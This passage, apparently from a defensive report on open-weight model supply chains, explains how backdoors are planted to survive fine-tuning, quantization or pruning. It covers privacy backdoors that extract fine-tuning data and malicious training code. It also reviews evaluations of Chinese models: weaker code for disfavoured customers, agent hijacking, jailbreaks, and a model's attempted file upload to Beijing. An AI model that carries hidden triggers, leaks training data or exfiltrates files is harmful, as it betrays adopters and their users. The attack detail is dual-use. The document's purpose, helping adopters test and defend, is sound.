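The attack depends heavily on how the adopter trains. Gloaguen and colleagues call it remarkably robust, but the advertising behaviour was usually weak in their tests on the smallest model. They tested nine changes to the training setup, one at a time, on three datasets. More than 10% of answers contained the advertisement in only 6 of the 27 cases. Doubling the learning rate, or cutting it to a fifth, brought the share below 5% on all three datasets. Using a simpler optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) reduced it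 to 0.4%. Training for 10,000 steps instead of 2,000 weakened the behaviour but left it in 8% to 31% of answers.

With a LoRA adapter, the range was 0.2% to 8.8%. But LoRA tends to preserve a backdoor that is already active, so no single training method is safest against both kinds of attack.

An attacker who publishes a model for thousands of strangers can tolerate these failures, because only some of those people need to use settings that let the attack work. A product that put advertisements in 4% of its answers would still have a serious fault. The tests of training choices also covered only advertising. The attack on safeguards started with much higher success rates, so it might withstand changes in those choices better.

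The tampering had some detectable effects on the released models. The 3-billion-parameter model's score fell from 57 to 43 on a programming benchmark and from 69 to 56 on school mathematics. An adopter who compared it with the original release would notice, but many altered models on sharing sites come with no such comparison. An attacker can also make a tampered model attractive to download. Gloaguen and colleagues made one that scored six percentage points higher than its untampered counterpart on tasks in Galician, a language that most models handle poorly. After it was fine-tuned on biomedical questions, 92% of its answers contained the advertisement.

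The models in these experiments had at most three billion parameters, because simulating fine-tuning at every step takes a lot of compute. It is unknown whether the method works on models of the size that companies usually build on. A developer able to pretrain such a model would have the resources to test this, but a lone attacker probably would not.

### Poison-then-Hide

*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) removed the main weakness of the 2019 attack on image models. It attacked vision encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers that other software can use, and let the adopter fine-tune every layer. The trigger is a faint pattern spread over the whole image.

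The attack has three stages. First, the attacker fine-tunes several copies of a clean encoder, as an adopter might, and searches for a pattern that pushes all the copies towards one chosen answer but doesn't affect the original. Next, the attacker trains the encoder on the adopter's likely task and the backdoor together. Finally, the attacker trains the encoder to stop giving the chosen answer when the pattern is present, then releases it.

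| Encoder and task | Possible answers | Attack success before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, aerial photographs | 45 | 0.01% | 87% |
| CLIP, aerial photographs | 45 | 6% | 60% |
| ResNet-18, house numbers | 10 | 7% | 54% |
| CLIP, tissue samples | 2 | 13% | 73% |
| ResNet-50, tissue samples | 2 | 58% | 98% |

The low figures in the "before" column are weaker evidence of concealment than they look. Before fine-tuning, the ResNet-50 encoder classified only 2% of ordinary aerial photographs correctly, about what guessing among 45 answers would achieve, so it was too inaccurate to reveal a backdoor in that task. The high figures for tissue samples overstate the attack's success. There are only two possible answers, so about half the images already belong to the attacker's chosen answer, and these count as successes. Jin and colleagues also report a stricter measure, which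 counts only images that the pattern switches from the other answer to the chosen one. On samples from a hospital absent from the fine-tuning data, the attack on the ResNet-50 model succeeded 92% of the time by the ordinary measure and 72% by the stricter one.

The second stage seems to matter most. The better the encoder had learned the adopter's task before release, the more often the backdoor worked after fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues suggest that the backdoor then shares features with the legitimate task, and that clean training therefore doesn't erase it. They don't claim to have established why fine-tuning brings it back.

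Their attacker needs to know more than the attacker in the language-model experiments. They must foresee the kind of task and the answer they want, and collect some similar images, though not necessarily from the same source. With ResNet-50, an attack prepared with one collection of aerial photographs succeeded 87% of the time, by the stricter measure, against an adopter who used another collection. But an attack prepared with photographs of house numbers almost never succeeded (0.04%) against an adopter who fine-tuned on handwritten digits, although the ten possible answers were the same. The attacker must also get the pattern into the images that the finished system receives. But unlike unprompted advertising, which any user can see, the behaviour stays invisible to anyone who doesn't have the pattern.

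Jin and colleagues also adapted Gloaguen and colleagues' method to image encoders, where it performed poorly. On CLIP with aerial photographs, the backdoor worked almost every time before fine-tuning but only 2% of the time afterwards. This is weak evidence about how the method performs on language models, for which it was designed.

### Compression and other changes to the weights

Before using a downloaded model, many adopters not only fine-tune it but also quantize it, storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) showed that an attacker could plant behaviour that becomes active only after quantization, and *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) showed the same for language models.

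The attack by Egashira and colleagues relies on rounding. If the compressed format can store only multiples of 0.1, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3, so an attacker can move a weight from 0.34 to 0.26 without affecting the compressed model. The researchers first trained a model to behave badly and worked out the range within which each weight would round to the same value. They then trained the bad behaviour away while keeping every weight inside its range. The full-precision model behaves well, but compressing it is guaranteed to bring back the bad behaviour. In one coding model with three billion parameters, 82.6% of the code it wrote was secure at full precision and 2.8% after compression to 8 bits. The untampered original scored 70.5%, so the tampered model looked safer before compression.

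The same reasoning applies to any change T that an attacker can roughly predict. The attacker replaces ft with T in the objective above, training θ to look normal while making A(T(θ)) low. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) used pruning, which deletes the less important weights. *All-in-One* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, 2026) then built single models that show the planted behaviour after quantization, pruning or merging with another model. Before any change, the tampered models showed the behaviour at most 6% of the time. Afterwards, it appeared at least 20% of the time in 137 of 156 combinations of model, behaviour and method. The largest model had eight billion parameters. Several compression methods that the attacker had not prepared for also activated the behaviour, as did ordinary fine-tuning in a preliminary experiment.

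A test result therefore applies only to the exact weights tested. Fine-tuning the model, merging an adapter, compressing the model and fine-tuning it again all change the weights.

### Testing after fine-tuning

An adopter should therefore test both the downloaded model and the finished one, in the compressed or merged form that users will reach. A published safety evaluation of the base model can't replace these tests, because the attacks above leave the results of such evaluations almost unchanged. Gloaguen and colleagues found that the behaviour appeared within a few hundred training steps, so a check early in fine-tuning can catch it.

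The tests should include questions unrelated to the adopter's task. After fine-tuning on biomedical questions, one of the tampered models answered a question about getting around without a car by recommending the McDonald's restaurants near public transport stations. An adopter who measured only its biomedical accuracy would have missed this.

Running the same tests before and after fine-tuning helps show where a fault came from. If a model starts producing advertising after training on mathematics, and neither the training data nor the base model's answers contained any, the base model is the most likely source. But fine-tuning also changes the behaviour of untampered models. When Gloaguen and colleagues fine-tuned the untampered 3-billion-parameter Llama model on code, its compliance with harmful requests rose from 4% to 43%. The tampered version reached 90%, but an adopter who saw only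 a rise to 43% could not tell whether anyone had tampered with the model.

As a control, the adopter can fine-tune a second base model on the same data and compare the two increases. If the download is someone's altered version of a well-known model, the original release is the natural control. If the adopter doubts the original developer, no clean copy exists, and another developer's model gives a rougher comparison because fine-tuning weakens safeguards faster in some models than in others.

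An adopter can also check for hidden behaviour before paying for fine-tuning, by compressing the downloaded model or adding random noise to its weights. Compressing Gloaguen and colleagues' smallest advertising model to 4 bits made the advertisement appear in 92% of answers, and adding enough noise made it appear in 99%. Half as much noise made it appear in only 12% of answers, and compression to 8 bits in only 0.4%. These results come from one small model, and an attacker who expected such a check might find a way to train the model to pass it.

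Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning misses planted behaviour that also needs a trigger if the tester doesn't know the trigger. Gloaguen and colleagues designed a model to advertise after fine-tuning only if the prompt contains a certain word. It did so in 40% to 68% of answers to prompts with the word and in at most 0.4% of answers to prompts without it. For the same reason, the comparison misses backdoors that persist through fine-tuning.

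*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that later fine-tuning erased some backdoors, left others wholly or partly in place, and rerouted others. A fault's disappearance can also be misleading, because further training may bring it back. When Jin and colleagues deleted the least active parts of a fine-tuned image model, the attack's success rate fell to 20%, but further training on clean data raised it to 48%. An adopter who retrains a model every few months therefore needs to repeat the tests each time, even if the previous version passed.

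## Base models built to leak the data used to fine-tune them

An attacker can tamper with a base model so that they can later recover data used to fine-tune it, a technique known as a privacy backdoor. This data may include customer messages, case files, or passwords that someone left in a document. The attacker needs either a copy of the fine-tuned model's weights or a way to send it prompts, but not access to the adopter's computers. If the adopter uses the model for a chatbot on a public website, anyone can send it prompts.

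Untampered base models also leak a little of the data used to fine-tune them, and a privacy backdoor has to exceed that baseline. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) fine-tuned four such models and prompted them for questions like those in the training data. They recovered about 1% to 3% of the training questions almost word for word.

### A unit that captures one record

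Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, hid training records in the weights themselves. A neural network is made of units, and a simple unit computes

h = max(0, w · x + b)

where x is the input, w holds the unit's weights and b is a constant called the bias. When the sum is negative, the unit outputs zero and training leaves its weights alone. When the unit fires on a record x, one training step changes w by −ηgx and b by −ηg. Here η is the learning rate and g is the rate at which the loss rises with the unit's output. The change in the weights is therefore the record multiplied by a number, and the change in the bias is that number. Dividing one by the other gives back the record.

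Suppose each record x consists of two numbers between 0 and 1. The attacker sets w = (1, 1) and b = −1.3, so the unit fires only on the few records whose numbers add up to more than 1.3. When training reaches the record (0.9, 0.5), the unit outputs 0.1. If ηg = 2, the training step changes w to (−0.8, 0) and b to −3.3. No record can now make w·x + b positive, so the unit never fires again and its weights stay fixed for the rest of training. An attacker who obtains the finished weights subtracts the original ones, which gives changes of −1.8, −1.0 and −2. Dividing the first two by the third recovers the record, (0.9, 0.5).

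This works only if g is large and positive. Feng and Tramèr connected the unit to the model's output through a very large weight, so the model predicts an essentially random label whenever the unit fires. With C possible labels, that label is wrong with probability 1 − 1/C, and the update that corrects the mistake shuts the unit. If the label is right, the unit opens further and later records overwrite the first. If two records in the same batch fire the unit, the attacker recovers a blend of both.

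Feng and Tramèr built many such units into BERT and an image model and recovered dozens of training examples, including a near-perfect copy of a question about how the date of Easter is determined. However, the attacker needed the fine-tuned weights, and the models were classifiers in which the adopter trained every weight. With queries alone, Feng and Tramèr recovered an image from a much smaller network, using arbitrary numerical inputs that no chat interface would accept. Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in another paper titled *Privacy Backdoors*, tried only to find out whether a record the attacker already had was in the fine-tuning data. Even that can be sensitive, for example if the data came from one clinic's patients.

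### Asking a finished model for its training prompts

*Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a two-stage attack that lets an attacker extract data from a language model just by sending it prompts and reading the replies.

Before publishing the model, the attacker trains it on ordinary prompts and answers, plus two kinds of added examples. In one kind, an instruction gives the first word of one of the ordinary prompts, and the correct answer is that whole prompt, word for word. In the other, the instruction gives a word that starts none of those prompts, and the correct answer is an apology. An adopter then fine-tunes the published model on private data.

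Once the adopter's product is online, the attacker sends it the same instruction with common first words, such as "What" or "Write", and collects many replies. The model learned to follow the instruction on the attacker's own prompts, but after fine-tuning it responds with prompts from the adopter's data.

The attack relies on the fact that much fine-tuning software, including the version of Hugging Face's TRL library that Zhang and colleagues used, computes the loss on prompts as well as answers by default. The model therefore learns to predict customers' questions, although it only needs to answer them. The questions are normally hard to extract through a chat interface, where the model writes only the assistant's side, but the planted instruction gives an attacker access to them.

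The attacker must control the model's training before release, but doesn't need the adopter's data or the fine-tuned model's weights or internal probabilities. The attacker does need to know which products use the model. In case adopters don't disclose this, the attacker can plant a second backdoor that makes the model answer a nonsense word with a set nonsense reply. Two models prepared this way gave the reply 99% and 81% of the time after fine-tuning, and models without the backdoor never did.

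Zhang and colleagues tested four Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using two private datasets of 5,000 examples each. In the realistic setting, the attacker took likely first words from public datasets and recovered up to 76.3% of the private prompts exactly. In the ideal setting, the attacker knew every first word and how many prompts began with it, and recovered 94.9% from the largest model, but only after collecting 200 replies per prompt in the dataset, or about a million in total. The realistic attack took 2,000 replies per first word, or up to 100,000 for the fifty most common words. Ordinary benchmarks did not reveal the tampering. The tampered 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 71.3% on a test of general knowledge, the same as the untampered one.

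These recovery rates depend heavily on the conditions. Furukawa and Oprea repeated the attack on 12 combinations of model and dataset and recovered only 0.2% to 5.7% of the prompts, even though they counted near matches. In half of the combinations, the tampered model leaked less than an untampered one. They collected far fewer replies and trained for three passes over the data instead of five. The number of passes probably matters a lot. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the similarity between the replies and the real prompts was 18% after three passes and 44% after five. Prompt length may matter too. The prompts in the finance dataset that both teams used average only 12 tokens, so the high recovery rates are weak evidence about long case files.

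### How the tested defences did

Zhang and colleagues measured most defences by a match ratio. If a reply and the real prompt share only their first p tokens, the ratio is 2p divided by their combined length, so two 12-token texts that share only their first six tokens score 50%. The table gives the average ratio after fine-tuning on general instructions.

| Model and change to the adopter's procedure | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
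|---|---|---|
| Untampered model, no change | 13.4% | 14.4% |
| Tampered model, no change | 29.8% | 43.3% |
| LoRA adapter | 30.6% | 40.0% |
| Compression to 8 bits after fine-tuning | 30.2% | 46.3% |
| Safety examples added to the data | 33.9% | 39.8% |
| No loss computed on prompts | 5.2% | not tested |

Only the last change made a real difference. Zhang and colleagues use it to explain why the attack works and don't count it among the defences, which they describe as unsatisfactory. But many adopters can make this change with little downside, since they want the model to learn the answers anyway. The evidence comes from one test on one model. The change also protects only the prompts, so confidential material in the answers remains exposed.

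Longer fine-tuning, which can help against other backdoors, made this one worse. The match ratio rose from 10.5% after one pass over the data to 62.9% after ten, because the model memorised the prompts better.

Differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can change the weights and adds random noise, stopped the extraction but made the model much less accurate. In a test on mathematics problems, it cut the match ratio from 50.9% to about 1%, while accuracy fell from 14.0% to between 1.2% and 4.6%. Weaker settings preserve more accuracy, but they are risky with an untrusted base model. The strength of the guarantee depends on a number ε. Roughly speaking, one record's presence can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, which is about 3,000 for ε = 8. Developers have accepted such values because they assumed real attackers get nowhere near the limit, but Feng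 and Tramèr built image models for which an attacker with only query access nearly reached it.

### Code that steals during offline training

Some models come with their own program code, often because they have an unusual design that standard software doesn't support. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face need the user to run such code. They then hid an attack in code of this kind, which can work even if the model's weights are sound.

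The adopter trains on a machine with no outside connection. As the data passes through the model, the supplied code searches for patterns typical of secrets, such as the word "key" close to an equals sign. For each secret it finds, it creates an extra training example that pairs a numbered request with the secret and a check code. The model learns these examples alongside the adopter's own, but the training log shows only the loss on the adopter's data. After the adopter puts the model online, the attacker sends the numbered requests one by one and uses the check codes to identify which replies are genuine.

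Li and colleagues inserted made-up passwords, card numbers, phone numbers and similar items into three datasets, about 170 to 850 in each. They recovered 98.4% of the items in programming data, 99.1% in company emails and 100% in medical questions, character for character, from a Llama model with three billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues' attack recovered none, because random strings don't follow from any predictable opening. The model's performance on its intended task stayed within 3% of normal. Li and colleagues' attack has a capacity limit, and recovery fell to 17% when the secrets made up 0.82% of the medical data instead of 0.37%.

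Training offline stops the code from sending anything out directly, but the finished weights still contain the secrets, and an outside attacker can extract them by querying the model once the adopter deploys it. The attacker can't do this if the adopter also keeps the finished model offline and lets only trusted staff use it.

Four security scanners raised no alerts about the training code, and none of 30 reviews by two AI models identified the theft. The models were asked for a routine safety check, with no mention of backdoors, so more specific instructions might have worked better. One review rated the code's unusual handling of gradients as a high risk to data integrity, though it misidentified its purpose. An adopter who refused to run any training code that nobody could explain would have rejected the package because of that gradient handling.

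### What an adopter can do

The most dependable measure is to remove secrets before training, since no attack can recover what was never in the training data. Li and colleagues recommend this but didn't test it as a defence. In their attack, simple rules found 98.9% of the fixed-format secrets, such as email addresses, phone numbers and credentials, in real company emails. About one in six of the passages flagged was a false alarm. An adopter could run similar rules on its own data and delete whatever they flag. Such rules won't catch a customer's account of an illness or a divorce, and cleaning often misses sensitive data. Li and colleagues cite Canadian regulators who found sensitive information in conversations that OpenAI had used for fine-tuning, despite filtering and human review. The adopter's approval rules need to cover whether the remaining data may be used for training at all.

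Li and colleagues' attack sits entirely in the supplier's code, so loading the weights without that code blocks it. An adopter can do this by using a standard library's own version of the model and leaving the option to trust remote code switched off. If no standard version exists, the adopter can choose another model or pay someone to trace what the code does with the training data. Avoiding the supplier's code does not protect against tampered weights. For those, Wen and colleagues suggest that developers publish checksums, short fingerprints of a file that change if anyone alters it. A matching checksum rules out later changes by someone else, but not tampering by the original developer.

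How much it helps to restrict access to the finished model depends on the attack. Feng and Tramèr's main attack needs the weights, so an adopter can defeat it by not publishing them. Limiting queries should reduce the damage from attacks that rely on many replies. When Furukawa and Oprea allowed more queries in their own attack, recovery from one model rose from 6.5% to 19.3%. But the operator of a service as busy as Airbnb's assistant may not notice the extra traffic, since 100,000 requests spread over three months would add less than 2% to its conversations. Li and colleagues' attack needs only about 880 queries for 850 secrets, by their calculation. Limiting the product to known users and watching for long series of near-identical requests is more likely to stop it than a daily cap. None of these studies tested a real access policy.

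Adopters who train on conversations with the public should also control who can contribute. Furukawa and Oprea's own attack used a sound base model and added 100 bad examples to about 5,000 good ones. On one model, this raised recovery from 2.4% to 8.4%. Computing the loss only on answers reduced the leakage, but the bad examples still increased it in most cases. The best filter they tried caught fewer than 40% of the bad examples.

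An adopter knows the training text, so they can also test whether the finished model has memorised it. A simple test is to ask for training prompts in various wordings and search the replies for matches. Zhang and colleagues tried this on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. When the planted instruction was in plain English, a differently worded request recovered 26.7% of the prompts, against 4.6% from an untampered model. When they replaced the instruction with a nonsense phrase, the same request recovered only 6.2%, although the attacker could still recover 35.9%. A high recovery rate is therefore good evidence of a problem, but a low rate does little to rule one out.

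A better test may be to have the model continue the text from the point where a user's message would begin, so that it writes the message itself. An adopter who holds the weights can do this, but outsiders usually can't. Zhang and colleagues used this method to study what their models had learned, not to screen them. It should show how much the model has memorised, and so how much a backdoor of this type could expose, even if nobody knows the trigger. It would probably miss secrets stored by Li and colleagues' code, because the model learns to produce those only in reply to the attacker's numbered requests.

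## What tests of released foreign models have found

Researchers planted every backdoor described so far, mostly in small models. Companies and government bodies have also tested models that major developers released, most of them Chinese. There is no public evidence that a major developer has released a model with a deliberate, hidden backdoor. But the tests found that some Chinese models write less secure code for certain customers, that they censor political topics, and that outsiders can easily manipulate some of them.

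### Code that gets worse for certain customers

Three companies have tested whether a model writes less secure code for customers the Chinese government might dislike. They kept the coding task the same and changed the description of the customer in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and comes before the user's first message.

The earliest of these studies is *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike ran the full DeepSeek-R1 model itself, so no filter on DeepSeek's servers could affect the answers. It combined 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer and sent each prompt five times, which gave 30,250 answers per model. Another language model scored the security of each program. With no customer mentioned, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's programs were vulnerable,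 compared with 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China has banned, also made the code significantly less secure. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after drawing up a detailed plan for the task.

Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) describes more than 2,800 trials that the consulting firm ran in May 2026 on four Chinese models and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. When the code was for a US government agency, Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130%, DeepSeek V4-Pro's by 20% and MiniMax M2.5's by 5%. The score of the fourth Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, did not change, and Claude's fell by 18%.

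The most direct test of security comes from Hirundo, a company that modifies open-weight models. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries*, describes how Hirundo had a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder repeatedly write the same small web service, where users could register, log in and store a private text. The model wrote 190 apps for each named customer and 380 for neutral ones. Hirundo then ran each app and attacked it with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark. Luria reports that apps for a US defence contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than apps for a Chinese one. The anoni.net community's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) gives the underlying rates as 70% and 59%.

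| Study and model | Comparison | Rates | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, DeepSeek-R1 | No customer / control system in Tibet | 19% / 27.2% vulnerable | 43% |
| Booz Allen, Qwen3-Coder | No customer / US federal agency | A score, not a rate | 130% |
| Luria, Qwen3-Coder | Chinese / US defence contractor | 59% / 70% hackable | 19% |
| Luria, Qwen3-Coder | Neutral / Hong Kong democracy group | About a third / nearly half leaked private texts | 28% |
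| Luria, Qwen3-Coder, told to write secure code | Neutral / US defence contractor | 59% / 74% hackable | 27% |

Even for the Chinese contractor, 59% of the apps were hackable, so most of the risk in these figures doesn't depend on the customer. AI models often write insecure code, and an adopter needs to test it whoever it is for. The 59% is not typical of all coding models, though. BaxBench's own ranking counts only apps that pass a full check of their functions. Luria counted every app that ran, because the stricter rule would have excluded most of what this small model wrote.

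### How well the comparisons hold up

All three studies included neutral customers, but they did not always use them as the baseline for their main result. Booz Allen's 130% figure comes from comparing a US federal agency with no customer. Its test plan also included a Chinese government agency, a local restaurant and a football club, which could show whether the change is specific to the US or occurs with any named organisation, but the published charts omit those comparisons. Luria's largest group of neutral apps is the baseline for the Hong Kong result, but the baseline for the 19% figure is the Chinese contractor.

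CrowdStrike and Booz Allen also tested non-Chinese models, while Hirundo tested only Qwen3-Coder and its own modified version of that model. CrowdStrike reports results for two Western open models but doesn't name them, so that part of its testing is hard to repeat.

The results also depend on how each study measured security. CrowdStrike used a language model to judge the code. A human checked 85 of its verdicts and found that it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. A program can contain the customer's name, as one app for Uyghurs did, so the name may have affected the judge's verdicts. Hirundo avoided this problem by attacking working apps.

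Booz Allen reports in its technical appendix that it ran 3,389 tests but, because of refusals, scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities. Spread evenly over five models and 27 descriptions, that is seven or eight programs for each pairing. The published text gives no significance tests or margins of error. The 130% is a change in an aggregate score, so it does not mean that 130% more programs were hackable. At least one claim in the appendix doesn't fit the firm's own data. Booz Allen writes that the Chinese models refused every China-related task for US agencies and accepted every matching task about Russia, but the highest refusal rate in its chart is 80%.

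Booz Allen and Hirundo both found that Qwen3-Coder wrote worse code for American government or defence customers, which is the nearest thing to a replication. But they used different tasks, measures and baselines, and the effect was far smaller in the study that attacked real apps. Hirundo also chose its task because it had shown the clearest gap in a trial of 11 tasks, so its result is a poor guide to the model's work in general. By 1 November 2026, anoni.net had found no outside replication and no response from the Qwen team. Anyone with suitable hardware could attempt a replication, since the model and the benchmark are public.

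None of the companies fine-tuned a model for an ordinary business task and then repeated the test, so it is unknown whether the effect would survive an adopter's training. However, CrowdStrike found the same pattern, often more strongly, in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on DeepSeek-R1's answers. If the original Llama model does not behave this way, the pattern passed into an American base model through fine-tuning, and an adopter who checks only the country where the original model was pretrained would miss it.

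Each company also has something to gain. CrowdStrike sells security products. Booz Allen works for the US government, promotes its ability to test foreign models, and uses its results to call for a ban on Chinese models in government and critical infrastructure. Hirundo published its findings together with a modified Qwen3-Coder that it presents as the fix. These interests are a reason to have an independent team repeat the measurements, though they don't make the measurements wrong.

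### Why the customer might affect the code

Chance could explain some of the individual gaps. CrowdStrike collected 250 answers for each description, so a rate of 27.2% means 68 vulnerable programs, about 20 more than expected at the ordinary rate. If the baseline also comes from 250 answers and all the answers are independent, a gap that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time, or three or four times in 120 comparisons. But chance would not explain why the gaps appeared for Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong out of a long list of descriptions.

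The same calculation gives a similar figure, between 2% and 3%, for Luria's comparison of the two defence contractors. Hirundo's four kinds of customer and two kinds of fault allow twelve comparisons, even without the runs that asked for secure code. According to anoni.net, the statistical tests in Luria's post found none of the three headline gaps likely to be due to chance. Someone could settle the matter by choosing one comparison in advance and running it on a thousand new programs. A gap due to chance would shrink towards zero or change direction.

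Another possibility is that the model picked up associations from its training data. Code written for small campaign groups may be more amateurish than code written for banks, and a model that imitates both would reproduce the difference without anyone intending it. In that case, similar gaps should appear in models from other countries and for customers with no political importance. Booz Allen's result for Claude fits this explanation, since mentioning a US agency also changed the security of an American model's code, although for the better. A tester could also examine a version of the model from before its developer trained it to follow instructions and political rules, since associations from pretraining should already be present.

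CrowdStrike suggests that the insecure code may be a side effect of censorship training. Chinese rules on public AI services forbid content that undermines the state, and developers train their models to comply. A model that learns to treat Falun Gong as objectionable may then do worse work when a prompt mentions it. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow behaviour produces bad behaviour elsewhere.

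The best evidence for this explanation comes from Hirundo, which used further training to remove Qwen3-Coder's political alignment. In the modified model, the three gaps were no longer statistically significant. But with 190 apps per customer, even a gap of nine percentage points can fall short of significance, so the gaps may have shrunk without disappearing. anoni.net also notes that a significant gap remained in another comparison, between the US contractor and a neutral customer, which Hirundo interprets as an effect of the type of organisation rather than the country.

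Other results fit the censorship explanation less well. Kimi K2.5 also refused politically sensitive tasks in Booz Allen's tests, yet its code was no worse for a US agency. A US defence contractor is also not an obvious subject for censorship. A cleaner experiment would be to give an American open-weight model the same kind of censorship training and compare its code before and after. The explanation would gain strong support if the code became worse only for the censored groups.

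The last explanation is that someone planted the behaviour. A saboteur would want code that works and contains a dependable flaw. In many of the laboratory experiments, the planted behaviour appeared in nearly every triggered test and almost never otherwise. By that measure, Luria's result for the two defence contractors is an attack success rate of 70% with a baseline of 59%. Some of the bad code is also easy to notice. CrowdStrike's example for a bank in Tibet was not valid PHP, and in one of Booz Allen's military tasks MiniMax M2.5 tried to load six software packages that don't exist. A patient saboteur might still prefer a weak effect because it is easier to deny, so the small gaps don't rule out intent.

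Evidence of planting would be stronger if the same exploitable flaw appeared repeatedly under one narrow condition and disappeared when the wording changed slightly. Training examples that pair certain customers with flawed code, or testimony from someone who made them, would be even more convincing. Nobody has published any such evidence. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model to write insecure code. Booz Allen writes that it has no proof of intent, and Hirundo concedes in an appendix that it cannot determine intent from its study. Luria describes the two earlier studies as "early evidence of backdoors", a stronger claim than either company made.

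The most likely cause, on present evidence, is some mixture of training-data associations and censorship side effects. The damage to a company whose app leaks its users' private texts is the same whatever the cause, but the cause affects what the adopter should expect next. A side effect is likely to be diffuse and to show up in ordinary testing of the generated code, while a planted flaw could be somewhere no tester thinks to look.

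### Censorship and resistance to attack

Political censorship in these models is easy to measure, and its cause is much clearer. anoni.net describes a test by Interpretic AI, which publishes an uncensored version of Qwen3.8-27B. Interpretic used another language model, which it does not name, to classify the original model's responses to 113 politically sensitive questions in Chinese, and 98 were classified as censored. The questions came from a February 2026 study in PNAS Nexus, which found that all models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but that the gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models was larger than the gap between languages.

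Political censorship resembles a backdoor in that the developer chose both the behaviour and the topics that trigger it. But Chinese law openly calls for it, and anyone can find it by asking the model about those topics. An adopter can then decide whether it matters for the product. It would probably matter for a news assistant and hardly at all for a tool that sorts invoices.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has measured both censorship and security. In September 2025, it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the downloaded weights itself, so the results apply to the weights an adopter would download.

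CAISI's most serious findings concerned attacks by outsiders. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email, to divert it from its task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on the leading American models. In the simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording a prompt to get around a model's refusals. The same DeepSeek model then answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

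Anyone who can email the agent can try to exploit these weaknesses, even if no one has sabotaged the model or given it a secret trigger. For developers building agents, they are a better-documented danger than a planted backdoor. CAISI tested the models only as released, so its figures may not hold after fine-tuning.

Later evaluations of Chinese models had more mixed results. CAISI's censorship score is the average share of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points that a model's answers agree with. Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, scored about 26% in Chinese but only 7% in English. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested a newer Chinese model against 31 publicly available hijacking attacks, delivered through emails, calendar events and documents. None ever succeeded. In a separate test, software searched for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted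 these for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even with a jailbreak, but refused none of ten tasks that involved building working exploits. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. In these security and safeguard tests, CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from its bare weights but left the American companies' outer safeguards on, including any filters that check prompts or answers. Some of the gap may therefore come from those filters rather than the models themselves, though an adopter who downloads GLM-5.2 does get it without such filters.

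CAISI's sponsor, the US Commerce Department, has a clear interest in the results. When CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Still, two findings suggest that politics did not dictate the later measurements. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 were favourable, and CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

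These evaluations do not establish that the models can be trusted, however. The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered only capability and cost. The British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart jointly examined how well Kimi K3, the model beneath Harvey's legal product, could carry out cyberattacks (UK AISI / CAISI (2026)). None of the published findings describes a search for hidden triggers or a comparison of code written for different customers.

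### An attempted upload to Beijing

In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere reported behaviour that looked more like spying. *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* describes a test in which Cohere asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools, but then tried to upload a file to an Alibaba Cloud storage area in Beijing. The attempt failed because the test environment had no outside connection.

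*Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model did this in fewer than one call in 100,000. When Cohere repeated the prompt, the model wrote a correct rule. Cohere then gave the model the beginning of its own network command and had it continue the command hundreds of times. In 23% to 36% of the continuations, the model tried to contact an address from which cloud servers collect temporary access keys. Critics objected that supplying the beginning of the command steers the model towards the behaviour. The percentages show what the model does once such a command has begun, and it very rarely begins one on its own.

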